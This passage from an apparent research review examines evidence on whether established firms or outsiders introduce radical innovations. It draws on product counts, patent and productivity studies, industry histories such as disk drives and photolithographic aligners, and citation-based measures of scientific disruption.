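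The post-war result also depends on a few companies. Of the 64 products, 31 are post-war, and six of those came from Sony or Philips, including the compact disc player, which they introduced together. Those six are not independent evidence about incumbents in general, so the range of uncertainty is wider than 10 to 48 per cent.

Crediting the first seller can favour incumbents. The dry copier counts as an incumbent's innovation because Haloid sold it, although the idea was Chester Carlson's. Chandy and Tellis checked whether incumbents had got their innovations by buying small firms, and whether entrants had sold technology developed inside incumbents, and found that both were rare. But Haloid did not buy a firm to get the copier, so the check could miss other cases like Carlson's.

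They argue that their rule mostly works against incumbents, because an established firm may hold back a new product to protect its existing sales, then move quickly once an outsider has launched one. This seems right about who ends up leading a market, but it has less bearing on who began the change. An observer watching for surprises would want to know about the outsider's launch.

### Every technology in seven markets

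Gerard Tellis returned to the question with Ashish Sood, another marketing scholar. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) covered every platform technology that any firm had ever sold in seven markets: electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. A platform technology works on its own scientific principle, so the LED and the incandescent bulb count as separate technologies, while a better filament counts as an improvement to the incandescent bulb.

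Sood and Tellis's count covers 36 technologies in seven markets, including several that never got beyond a niche. It therefore avoids one weakness of Chandy and Tellis's count, which leaves out most commercial failures. But it does not include inventions that never went on sale, and Sood and Tellis chose the markets partly because earlier researchers had studied some of them.

A firm counts as an incumbent here if it already competed in the market, even with a minor share. In lighting, Edison's company introduced the incandescent lamp in 1879 and the Cooper Hewitt Lamp Company introduced arc-discharge lighting in 1908. Both were small firms. Philips, by then an incumbent, introduced two more technologies. RCA, a large electronics company that was new to lighting, introduced the LED in 1971.

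Sood and Tellis also recorded how each technology performed when it first went on sale. Entrants introduced 47 per cent of the 17 technologies that started out worse than the dominant one on the main measure, such as light per watt, and 58 per cent of the 19 that started out better. Neither share differs significantly from a half. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption predicts the opposite pattern, with entrants introducing the inferior technologies and incumbents the superior ones.

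Those percentages correspond to 8 of 17 and 11 of 19, so entrants introduced 19 of the 36 technologies, or 53 per cent. Sood and Tellis write in their discussion that incumbents introduced more technologies than entrants, but their table shows 17 from incumbents and 19 from entrants.

The entrants' share of 53 per cent may be a little high for established industries. The 36 cases include the first technology in each market, and a firm can hardly be an incumbent in a new market. Utterback mostly left such cases unclassified. If entrants introduced the first technology in all seven markets, leaving those cases out would reduce their share to 12 of 29, or 41 per cent.

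Sood and Tellis also counted cases of firm disruption, in which a company selling a new technology gains a bigger market share than the largest company selling the most popular technology. This happened in only eight of the 36 cases. Incumbents were responsible for five of these and entrants for three, which is 29 per cent of the technologies that incumbents introduced and 16 per cent of those that entrants introduced.

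They conclude that disruption is much more likely to come from an incumbent. Their evidence is a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. In simplified form, with h for that yearly chance,

ln h = baseline − 3.02 × (1 if the firm is an entrant, 0 if not) + other terms

so an entrant's hazard is e^(−3.02), or about one-twentieth, of an otherwise similar incumbent's. The raw shares, 16 and 29 per cent, suggest roughly one-half. Part of the gap could reflect the other terms, which include price, firm size and how fast the technology was improving. But the model estimates 11 quantities for firm disruption from only eight events, far too few to estimate them reliably. The count of five against three is safer, and it does not show a clear advantage for either side.

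The firm that introduced a technology often did not go on to lead the market. Optel introduced the liquid crystal display, but Samsung used it to overtake the incumbents and become the market leader.

### Patents and productivity growth

Histories of products rely on a researcher's judgement about which innovations mattered. Patents allow a much larger count with less judgement. Choi, Braguinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, looked for patents that combine two kinds of technology for the first time, which they call novel patents. For example, Nike filed one in 2006 that combined wireless signalling with clothing and shoes so that athletes could monitor their performance.

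American patent examiners assign each invention to one or more technical classes. Choi and colleagues checked whether any pair of classes on a patent had appeared together on an earlier one, starting with patents granted in 1976. They counted how many novel patents came from "mega firms", which NBER's *The Role of Mega Firms in Patenting and Follow-On Innovation* defines as the 50 publicly traded American companies with the highest annual sales.

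The mega firms' share fell from 1980 until about 2000, then climbed to its highest level since 1980. ITIF's *Megafirms' Share of Novel Patent Applications Had Risen to 32-33 Percent* (2023), which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts the share at 22 to 23 per cent in the early 1980s, 14 per cent in 2000 and 32 to 33 per cent in 2016. NBER's figure for the early 2000s is only about 8 per cent of the total for all patenting organisations, so ITIF's shares probably refer to a narrower group. The level is therefore uncertain, but the fall and recovery are better established. Choi and colleagues found the same recovery in firm-level regressions that control for size and total patenting.

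Even with the top 50's share at 33 per cent, two-thirds of novel patents came from other organisations. Most of those organisations were probably not entrants, since a medium-sized company may have been in its industry for decades. Membership of the top 50 also changes. Reason quotes the economist Serguey Braguinsky, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that new mega firms were small start-ups about 20 years earlier. The same company can therefore count as an outsider when it first becomes known and as a giant when it files most of its patents.

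A novel patent also falls far short of a radical innovation. The 7,246 classes in use by 2016 allow about 26 million possible pairs, and Choi and colleagues found that 42 per cent of novel patents had no follow-on patent using the same combination within five years. The early figures are the least reliable, because a pair that inventors had last used before 1976 would look new in 1980.

After 2001, however, novel patents from mega firms attracted more follow-on patents on average than those from other firms, and were more likely to become hits. This fits Chandy and Tellis's finding that large firms matter more than they used to, but the timing differs. They compared the periods before and after the Second World War, while the mega firms' share of novel patents fell for two decades after 1980.

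In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) estimated how much of overall productivity growth comes from new firms, using records of American private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013. They conclude that most growth came from incumbents, largely through improvements to their existing products. They infer this from employment data, in which firms less than five years old employed a modest share of workers, and few firms grew or shrank as sharply as they would if newcomers were constantly taking over rivals' markets.

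A year later, Peter Klenow published a rather different result in *Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2020). He and Li measured each firm's innovation using the plants it opened and closed, the market share of those plants, and how fast its surviving plants grew. They estimate that firms up to five years old produced almost half of growth from 1982 to 2013, about three times their share of employment. Large established firms employed a quarter of workers but produced a tenth of growth.

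The two results are closer than they seem, because "almost half" from young firms leaves slightly more than half for older ones. Both studies find that improvements to a firm's own products mattered more than taking over rivals' markets. But per worker, young firms contributed about three times the average and large established firms 0.4 times the average (a tenth divided by a quarter), a ratio of more than seven to one.

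Neither paper studies radical innovation directly. A new restaurant chain that opens many branches adds to measured growth without any new technology, and a radical product may take decades to affect productivity. The studies also define an entrant by its age rather than by whether it is new to the industry. By that definition, General Motors was an incumbent when it began to make locomotives, and a new laboratory founded by an industry's best engineers would be an entrant.

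The balance can also move towards newcomers. Yan, Yin and colleagues applied a similar method to Chinese firms in *Creative Destruction, New Varieties, or Improvements of Existing Products?* They attribute more than 60 per cent of productivity growth to incumbents' improvements to their own products, but find that new entrants' contribution rose from about 18 per cent in 1998–2001 to 33 per cent in 2002–2007. The postwar American shift towards incumbents is therefore not a general rule.

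### Why the shares differ

The next table compares the three counts of innovations, excluding cases that Utterback did not classify. Patents and productivity growth measure different things, so their figures do not belong in the same column.

| Count | Innovations | Entrants' share |
|---|---|---|
| Utterback, all classified cases | 42 | 64% |
| Competence-destroying only | 27 | 85% |
| Competence-enhancing only | 15 | 27% |
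| Chandy and Tellis, all radical innovations | 53 | 53% |
| Before the Second World War | 30 | 73% |
| After the Second World War | 23 | 26% |
| Sood and Tellis, all technologies | 36 | 53% |

The totals differ less from study to study than the parts of each study differ from one another. Utterback's figure is the highest, probably because he drew on research into industries that newcomers had disrupted. The two counts with stated rules for choosing cases both give 53 per cent. That agreement is partly luck, since samples of this size could easily differ by ten points or more. These two studies also share an author and a method, so an error in one could recur in the other.

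The type of product does not explain why entrants' share is higher in Utterback's list than in Chandy and Tellis's. In Utterback's list, entrants made 15 of the 18 classified innovations in assembled products, or 83 per cent, but only 12 of the 24 in bulk products. Chandy and Tellis studied almost only assembled products, so if Utterback's pattern held, entrants would have dominated their list. They did before the war, with 73 per cent, but not afterwards.

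Entrants' share may have fallen after the war because competence-destroying changes became rarer in these industries and more innovations built on what the leaders could already do. Philips introduced the cassette player, the laser disc player and, with Sony, the compact disc player, and probably drew on its experience with each to develop the next. Chandy and Tellis instead suggest that large firms had more money and technical skill for increasingly complex products, and had reorganised to be more open to new ideas. Coding their 53 innovations by effect on competence would be a fairly simple way to separate the two explanations, but nobody has done it.

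Disagreements over who deserves credit for a single innovation have little effect on the totals. Utterback counts the electric typewriter as an entrant's innovation and Chandy and Tellis count it as an incumbent's, but reclassifying one case raises the entrants' share in Chandy and Tellis's count by only about two percentage points. Six of their 25 incumbent cases would have to be reclassified to bring that share up to Utterback's 64 per cent. Crediting the original inventors might do that, but nobody has traced them for the whole list.

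The best single estimate is that entrants introduce about half of radical innovations, and a reasonable range is a quarter to two-thirds. The low end comes from post-war consumer electronics and office products, and the high end from Utterback's mixed pool. His 85 per cent figure applies only to changes that make the leaders' skills obsolete, and it is usually clear only in hindsight which changes those are.

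In Chandy and Tellis's sample, small and medium-sized outsiders introduced 42 per cent of the radical innovations over the whole period. After the Second World War, small and medium-sized firms, including incumbents, introduced only 26 per cent, so outsiders of that size introduced at most that share.

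## Industry histories: why established firms miss some changes and lead others

Entrants' share of radical innovations varies widely, and counts alone cannot explain why. To find explanations, economists and management scholars have studied single industries, interviewing engineers and reconstructing sales and research budgets. They disagree mainly about whether established firms that miss a change are unwilling or unable to make it.

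### What a leader stands to lose

A firm that earns 100 a year from a product nobody else sells would gain only 20 a year by replacing it with a better product that earns 120. An entrant that took over the market with the better product would gain the full 120. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the entrant will go ahead and the incumbent will not. Economists call this difference in incentives the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

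Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist facing entry has more to lose from letting a rival in than the rival has to gain. *R&D investments and the persistence of monopoly* (2005) explains that they compare the contest to an auction for the new technology. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 now and would earn 120 with the new technology. If it did nothing and an entrant got the technology, the entrant would earn 60 and competition would cut the incumbent's profit to 40. The technology is then worth 120 − 40 = 80 to the incumbent and only 60 to the entrant, so the incumbent should outbid it. This holds whenever a monopolist would earn more than two competing firms would earn together.

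Which argument applies depends on how likely the incumbent thinks entry is. If p is the probability that the entrant launches when the incumbent does not, then

incumbent's gain = 120 − [(1 − p) × 100 + p × 40] = 20 + 60p

The entrant's gain is 60, so the incumbent has the stronger incentive only if p is above two-thirds. If the new product is so good that nobody buys the old one, the entrant would earn 120 and leave the incumbent with nothing. The incumbent's gain would then be 20 + 100p, which at most equals the entrant's 120.

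Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had tacitly assumed that patents cannot be sold. If they can be sold, an entrant that can develop the technology more efficiently always wins the race, and either firm might then buy the other's patent. An incumbent could therefore end up owning an advance that an outsider developed.

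Federico Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* is more favourable to incumbents. It concludes that if anyone can enter the race and the leader can commit to research spending in advance, the leader invests more than any outsider and chooses more radical innovations. In the sum above, free entry pushes p towards 1. Somebody will replace the old product anyway, so the leader's present profit is no longer a reason to wait.

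Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these motives in the hard disk drive industry, where manufacturers moved through five disk sizes, from 14 inches across to 2.5. According to an earlier version of the paper (Igami 2013), only about half of the firms that made one size ever made the next, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami estimated how readily buyers swapped one size for the other, and from that how much profit each firm would make with any given number of rivals. Igami then used the timing of launches to infer what launching the new size cost incumbents and entrants, and re-ran the model with firms ignoring one motive at a time. Incumbents' reluctance to undercut their own sales explained at least 57 per cent of the gap between incumbents and entrants in launching the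 new size. Incumbents launched later even though they had strong reasons to block rivals and could launch more cheaply than entrants.

The 57 per cent estimate is only as reliable as Igami's model, which infers launch costs from firms' behaviour. Drive makers also broadly agreed on which size came next, so the replacement effect here explains who brought a known idea to market but is little help in explaining who has new ideas.

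### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Disk-drive incumbents could make the new product but held back, whereas incumbent makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that project circuit patterns through a mask onto silicon wafers, tried and mostly failed. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) draws on data from every product development project in the aligner industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviews with more than a hundred people. Four times in that period an entrant took the lead with a new type of machine, although the basic technology hardly changed. The table gives shares of cumulative sales up to 1986.

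| Type of aligner | Leading seller | Leader of the previous type |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, no share listed |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Henderson and Clark explain the failures by separating knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. A maker of ceiling fans understands motors and blades. A portable fan uses much the same motor and blades, but the size of the motor affects the airflow in ways the maker has never had to consider.

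Early in an industry's life, firms try many ways of arranging a product's parts. Once the industry settles on a standard design, they set up a team for each part and stop exploring alternatives. Their knowledge of how the parts fit together is then mostly held in habits: which teams talk to each other, which information engineers ignore and which fixes they try first. When the arrangement changes, these habits mislead people whose skills still seem to apply. A completely new technology is easier to recognise as a threat, because everyone can see that the old skills no longer apply.

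Kasper Instruments is the clearest case of an established firm missing the importance of a change. In 1973 it supplied about half of the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer and can damage it. That year it introduced the first aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. The mechanism that sets this gap had barely mattered in a contact machine, but in the new machine the whole image depended on it. Kasper modified its old mechanism only slightly and sold the machine as a routine addition to its range.

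Kasper originated the proximity aligner, but Canon, a new entrant, made the design practical and led the market. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' own processing, which it believed had been the main cause of trouble with contact machines. Its engineers inspected Canon's aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own, because their criteria left out the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

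GCA's engineers later made the same mistake when they called Nikon's machine a copy. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast how each component of the scanner and the stepper would improve, but missed how better lenses and light-sensitive coatings would combine to favour the stepper.

Henderson and Clark sent their draft histories to the people they had interviewed and then corrected the drafts. Much of their evidence is still the recollection of people who knew how each contest had ended, and it covers only four changes of leader in one small industry. Kasper also suffered from rapid changes of top management and trouble with high-volume manufacturing. But Henderson and Clark's explanation fits other cases. Xerox had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, but it took almost eight years to respond properly to the small, reliable copiers that competitors brought out in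 the mid-1970s, and it lost half its market share.

### The customers a firm listens to

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, argued that existing customers influenced which changes established disk-drive firms led and which they missed. These firms led in costly new components that improved what their customers already paid for, such as storage capacity and recording density. Entrants led when drives became smaller, lighter and more rugged but held less data.

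*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) explains how established firms can miss a change. Firms tend to improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, until the products offer more performance than many buyers want. A newcomer then offers something worse by the usual measure but cheaper, smaller or more convenient, often to people the leaders find unprofitable to serve. The leaders' best customers do not want it, so the leaders' managers have little reason to invest in it. The newcomer improves the product until mainstream customers will accept it, and so moves up the market.

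The transistor radio fits both this account and Henderson and Clark's. Engineers at RCA, the American electronics company, built a portable prototype in the mid-1950s from technology the company already knew well, but RCA saw little reason to pursue what seemed an inferior product. Sony used a small transistor radio to enter the American market, and for many years made its radios under licence from RCA.

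Christensen and Igami agree that established disk-drive makers could have built the next generation of drives and that entrants did so first. Christensen argues that waiting was a mistake because managers overlooked a market they could have won. Igami argues that the firms calculated correctly, since launching early would have reduced sales of their existing drives.

### Testing Christensen's cases

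In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), King and Baatartogtokh checked 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had presented as examples of disruptive innovation. They interviewed 82 experts, most of them academics, according to *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. They did not mention the theory until the end of each interview, to avoid leading the experts. The table shows how many cases fitted each part of the theory.

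| Part of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Leaders were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| The improvements outran customers' needs | 17 |
| Leaders had the means to respond | 47 |
| Leaders floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The total is only seven mainly because of the second row, which limits the number of cases that could have passed all four tests to 17. The last two parts matter more for the question of who makes leaps. In 30 cases the leaders had no realistic way to respond. American law schools, for example, risked losing accreditation if they taught too many hours online, and sawmills had no expertise in plastics. In 29 cases the newcomers did not ruin the leaders, and some incumbents benefited. Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases as illustrations, so a neutral sample would probably contain fewer failed leaders. However, there was only about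 one expert per case, so a single opinion often settled the classification.

Some of Christensen's forecasts also proved wrong. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch drives, but the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes stayed dominant and manufacturers dropped the 1.8-inch size. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. But X-ray tomography and MRI improved faster, and hospitals now use ultrasound mainly for specialised purposes such as prenatal care.

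The historian Jill Lepore went further and accused Christensen of distorting the disk-drive evidence, a charge Raynor recounts in a reply, Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. Data that Igami compiled separately from the industry's annual directories support Christensen on the basic pattern, showing that incumbents lagged entrants across several generations of drives. Seagate, a leading drive maker, overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead. But an expert on the industry told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate and other firms usually responded well to such threats.

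Christensen and colleagues reply that many people use "disruption" for any new threat. They found 66,773 general-interest articles that used the terminology, compared with 133 in management journals. They also treat cases that don't fit the theory as reasons to refine it. An innovation can disrupt one firm and help another, as the internet hurt shops but suited mail-order retailers. Some leaders survive by setting up a separate unit with its own processes, as one newspaper did when it moved into digital publishing.

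These refinements make the theory more accurate but harder to test. If an innovation counts as disruptive only relative to a firm's way of making money, an observer who already knows the outcome can make almost any case fit the theory. There is better support for the narrower claim that incumbents tend to neglect products their present customers do not want, and sometimes lose their lead as a result.

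Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans's blog, offers an explanation for this neglect that doesn't assume incumbents are short-sighted. Most technologies that start out worse stay worse, so an incumbent that put them all into its products would disappoint its customers for no benefit. An entrant has no customers to disappoint and can test the idea more cheaply. If the test succeeds, everyone can see the result, and the incumbent can offer to cooperate.

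Sheer numbers also help entrants. King and Baatartogtokh found that newcomers vastly outnumbered established firms in at least 30 per cent of the 77 cases. Hundreds of restaurant chains opened along America's new highways after the Second World War. Older chains such as Howard Johnson's also tried new formats, but McDonald's and Burger King, two of the newcomers, picked better ones.

### Why incumbents invest and still lose

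Incumbents can fail even when they are willing to invest. Henderson and Clark found that in nearly every wave of new aligners the established firm invested heavily in the next generation and had little success. *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) found that incumbents in the same industry spent more than entrants on incremental improvements, and that their research on radical ones was significantly less productive than the entrants'. *When innovations threaten the organizational model* (Gans, 2016), which draws on Henderson's research, reports that entrants took more than half the market, on average, in the first year of a new design, while an incumbent that was first with a new design gained only 7 per cent.

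Firms in trouble may also invest in the wrong technologies. J.P. Eggers, a management scholar interviewed in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, studied patents in medical devices, drugs, computers, semiconductors and cars with Aseem Kaul. They identified potentially radical inventions by their unusual combinations of citations. Established firms produced most of these inventions and usually succeeded when they tried. But the most capable firms had little motive to try, and struggling firms searched most radically in the technologies where they were failing and their skills were weakest. Like the counts of novel patents, these findings are better evidence of who attempts new things than of who changes an industry.

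Old and new businesses inside one company can also interfere with each other. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson examine IBM after the arrival of the personal computer and Microsoft after the web browser. Both companies responded strongly at first but struggled later because their old and new businesses had to share assets, such as reputation with customers, that each needed to use differently. This is a problem for the advice to set up a separate unit. Even if the unit builds a good product, the company then has to bring it back into the main business, and Gans finds that many cannot.

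Sometimes an established firm's assets do not suit the new business. To copy the low-cost airlines, an established American carrier would have needed different aircraft, workers, airports and gates. Bethlehem Steel had promised pensions and health care to a growing number of retired workers, and it could not fund them from its profits once trade protection ended. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts argued that Sony should have prepared to leave the display market when digital screens replaced tubes, because it had no advantage there and lost money by staying. An incumbent can therefore miss a change because its managers judged correctly that they could not compete successfully.

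### When leaders arrive late and win

An incumbent can survive being slow to adopt a new technology if customers need something that only it has. Typesetting machines changed from hot metal to photography, then to cathode ray tubes and, in 1976, to lasers. Three firms dominated the hot-metal era, and all three built photographic machines. Intertype was first, but it attached the new technology to its existing design. Mergenthaler's first attempt failed. The company hired experts in the new technology, had them work closely with an existing team, and took ten years to bring out its machine.

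Mergenthaler survived the delay because newspapers and publishers wanted to keep their typefaces, and the established firms owned them. Anyone who wanted Helvetica had to go to Mergenthaler. The other two firms also owned typefaces, so Gans concludes that ownership gave the firms time and that Mergenthaler used it well with its new design.

Canon, which had entered aligners with the proximity machine, also tended to be late to new generations of the technology. It kept teams with experience across several generations and learned from competitors' machines. It outlasted most of its rivals but did not keep the lead. Gans credits it with holding its market share through every wave, but in Henderson and Clark's figures its share fell from 67 per cent of proximity aligners to 21 per cent of scanners and 9 per cent of first-generation steppers.

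Incumbents can also buy the newcomer or license its technology. Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu studied more than 50 years of start-ups in automatic speech recognition. Entrants introduced most of the technologies that began worse than existing ones but improved quickly, and they typically later sold themselves to incumbents or cooperated with them. Vlingo, for example, released a mobile app in 2010 that let people speak naturally, while existing software recognised only set phrases. The app was less accurate at first, and to prove that people wanted it, Vlingo had to compete with the companies it hoped to supply. Disney worked with Pixar on computer animation and later bought it.

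Large size helps whichever firm can use it, and that firm may be neither the old leader nor a small newcomer. In at least 40 per cent of the 77 cases, changing conditions made large-scale operation more profitable. Online bookselling favoured the firm that first reached a high volume of sales. Borders, a large American bookseller, had invested heavily in superstores, which needed nearly all their customers to cover fixed costs. Amazon took enough of those customers to make the stores a burden.

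A firm's survival is weak evidence that it led a change. Gans treats Fujifilm as a photographic company that mastered digital technology because it had defined its business more broadly than Kodak. But King and Baatartogtokh point out that Fujifilm's digital cameras barely covered their operating costs, and that the company prospered in coatings, cosmetics and document processing. Fujifilm handled the end of film well, but other firms led digital photography.

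### Conditions that favour outsiders

The histories suggest six conditions. Most rest on one or two industries, and nobody has tested them together on a sample that includes the changes incumbents led without trouble. Christensen thought no other industry had changed as fast as disk drives. The conditions are therefore a checklist, and counting how many hold would not give a probability.

| Outsiders do better when | How to check | Evidence |
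|---|---|---|
| The new product would replace the leaders' own sales, and they see no rival close to launching it | Estimate the share of leaders' revenue at risk, and look for working demonstrations elsewhere | Disk drives |
| The leaders' main customers would rate the first versions worse | Compare early versions on the measures those customers use to choose | Disk drives, transistor radios |
| The change rearranges familiar parts in a way that cuts across the leaders' teams | See whether leaders' own attempts perform worse than newcomers' built from similar parts | Aligners, copiers |
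| A convincing trial is cheap enough for many groups to attempt | Compare its cost with what a small organisation can raise, and count the groups trying | Restaurant chains, speech recognition |
| A newcomer can obtain everything else it needs to grow | List the factories, distribution, data and capital required, and see who controls them | Typesetting, where it failed |
| Leaders cannot copy, license or buy the advance in time | Compare the time they need with the newcomer's rate of growth, and check for legal barriers to a purchase | Aligners, where it held; speech recognition, where it failed |

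The first four conditions mostly affect who originates an advance or first sells it, and the last two affect who leads afterwards. An outsider who meets only the first four may well make the leap and then become a supplier or subsidiary of an incumbent. The third condition is the hardest to check in advance. Kasper and GCA both had access to a rival's machine and thought it was a copy, so a leader's opinion that a newcomer has done nothing new is poor evidence that the condition fails. A safer test is to have someone outside the leading firms measure how the two products perform by the newcomer's criteria.

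## Publication records: whether outsiders produce the more original science

Papers and patents record ideas earlier than counts of radical products do, often years before anything goes on sale. They also number in the tens of millions, so researchers can compare insiders with outsiders without relying on a few dozen famous cases. Since nobody can read that many papers, researchers infer a paper's originality from the work it cites and the later work that cites it.

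### What citation measures capture

The best-known measure is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. A paper scores as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

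disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If 10 later papers cite a paper without its references, 4 cite it with its references and 6 cite only the references, the paper scores (10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3. Scores range from −1, when all the later papers cite the paper with its references, to 1, when they all cite it without them.

Measures of novelty are based on a paper's reference list. The usual one, atypicality, takes each pair of journals or conferences the paper cites and compares how often the pair appears in other papers' reference lists with how often it would appear by chance. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are rare relative to chance.

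Neither measure detects a leap in capability. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One proposed self-organised criticality, a theory of how some systems drive themselves to a tipping point, and later papers mostly cite it without its predecessors. The other reported that sodium gas had formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter physicists had already predicted. Later papers almost always cite it with its predecessors, so it scores as a development of earlier work, although it won Wolfgang Ketterle a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize. The YBCO superconductor, one of AI Impacts' ten large leaps, would probably score low for the same reason, because physicists cite it together with Bednorz and Müller's discovery. Citation studies are therefore better evidence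 about who has new ideas than about who makes leaps in capability.

### Fields that lose their star

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in the American life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used an algorithm from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to find work on the same topics as each scientist's recent papers. The algorithm compares words and subject keywords and ignores citations. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive.

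After a star died, the star's former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by about 8.5 per cent, which made up for the whole decline within five years. The rise was largest among papers that other scientists later cited heavily.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
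| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield. Few of these scientists can have been beginners, since only about 1 per cent of the papers in the sample came from scientists publishing for the first time. The outsiders worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on recent research from outside it.

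The stars had rarely controlled access directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. But after the deaths, outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent in the subfields of the more heavily cited stars and by about 4 per cent in the others. Azoulay and his co-authors conclude that the prospect of challenging an eminent scientist is enough to keep outsiders away. Outsiders' papers also increased less in tight-knit subfields and in those where the star's co-authors held influential positions, although chance could explain some of these differences.

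The timing of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield's science, and the main results hold when only sudden deaths are counted, so this is unusually good evidence that a dominant insider holds outsiders back. When outsiders contribute little to a field with strong leaders, it therefore doesn't follow that they lack ideas. The new papers were not especially disruptive, however, and Azoulay and colleagues describe them as many small revolutions. They also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where research needs expensive equipment and is therefore concentrated in a few large teams. In this respect, training the largest AI models is more like particle physics than like work in a medium-sized biology laboratory.

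### Experts from distant fields

Outsiders to a field are often experts in another. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines*, Shi and Evans (2023) examined tens of millions of papers and patents. They built a model that predicts which keywords appear together and which journals are cited together, and measured a paper's surprise by how unlikely its combination was. Surprising papers were more likely to be among the 10 per cent most cited. They came most often from scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant field, and less often from individuals with varied interests or teams drawn from different fields.

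An unexpected combination may attract attention without working any better than what the field already had. Contests are a more direct test, because the sponsor has to decide whether a solution works. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to outside solvers. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges did not know who had submitted each solution. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise lay from the problem's field. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani regard as outsiders to the scientific establishment, also did significantly better than men.

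The setting favours outsiders, though. Companies tend to post problems that their own specialists could not solve, so the field's standard methods have often already failed. Scientists from distant fields also probably enter only when they have a promising idea, whereas specialists might enter with a routine one. The results support opening a problem to a large crowd, but with thousands of scientists competing over 166 problems, any one outsider was unlikely to win. The problems were also well defined in advance, which is rarely true of a new approach to a whole technology.

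### The dispute over small teams

Studies of team size are relevant here only if "outsider" means a small organisation, because two leading insiders can also form a small team. Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and more than 65 million in their 2019 version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They found that as teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the 5 per cent most cited papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the 5 per cent most disruptive.

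Some of this reflects differences between scientists and subjects, but about two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concluded that funders should act more like venture capitalists and back many small, unconnected efforts.

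The pattern consistently failed to hold in fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the data left out conference papers. AI is one of these fields, so the study would be a poor guide to AI even if nobody disputed it.

Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the finding mostly comes from how the index works. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes later papers more likely to cite one of those references along with the original paper, which moves them from F to B. It also brings in more papers that cite only the references, which raises R. In about 47 million papers, the average score turned negative at around 11 references, was lowest at around 30 and then stayed near zero.

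Huang and Xie deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive. Huang and Xie also designed a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on 1,469 papers that experts had singled out through Nobel Prizes and other honours, pairing each at random with an ordinary paper. The new measure ranked the honoured paper higher in 94 to 98 per cent of pairs, depending on the honour, compared with 26 to 79 per cent for the standard index.

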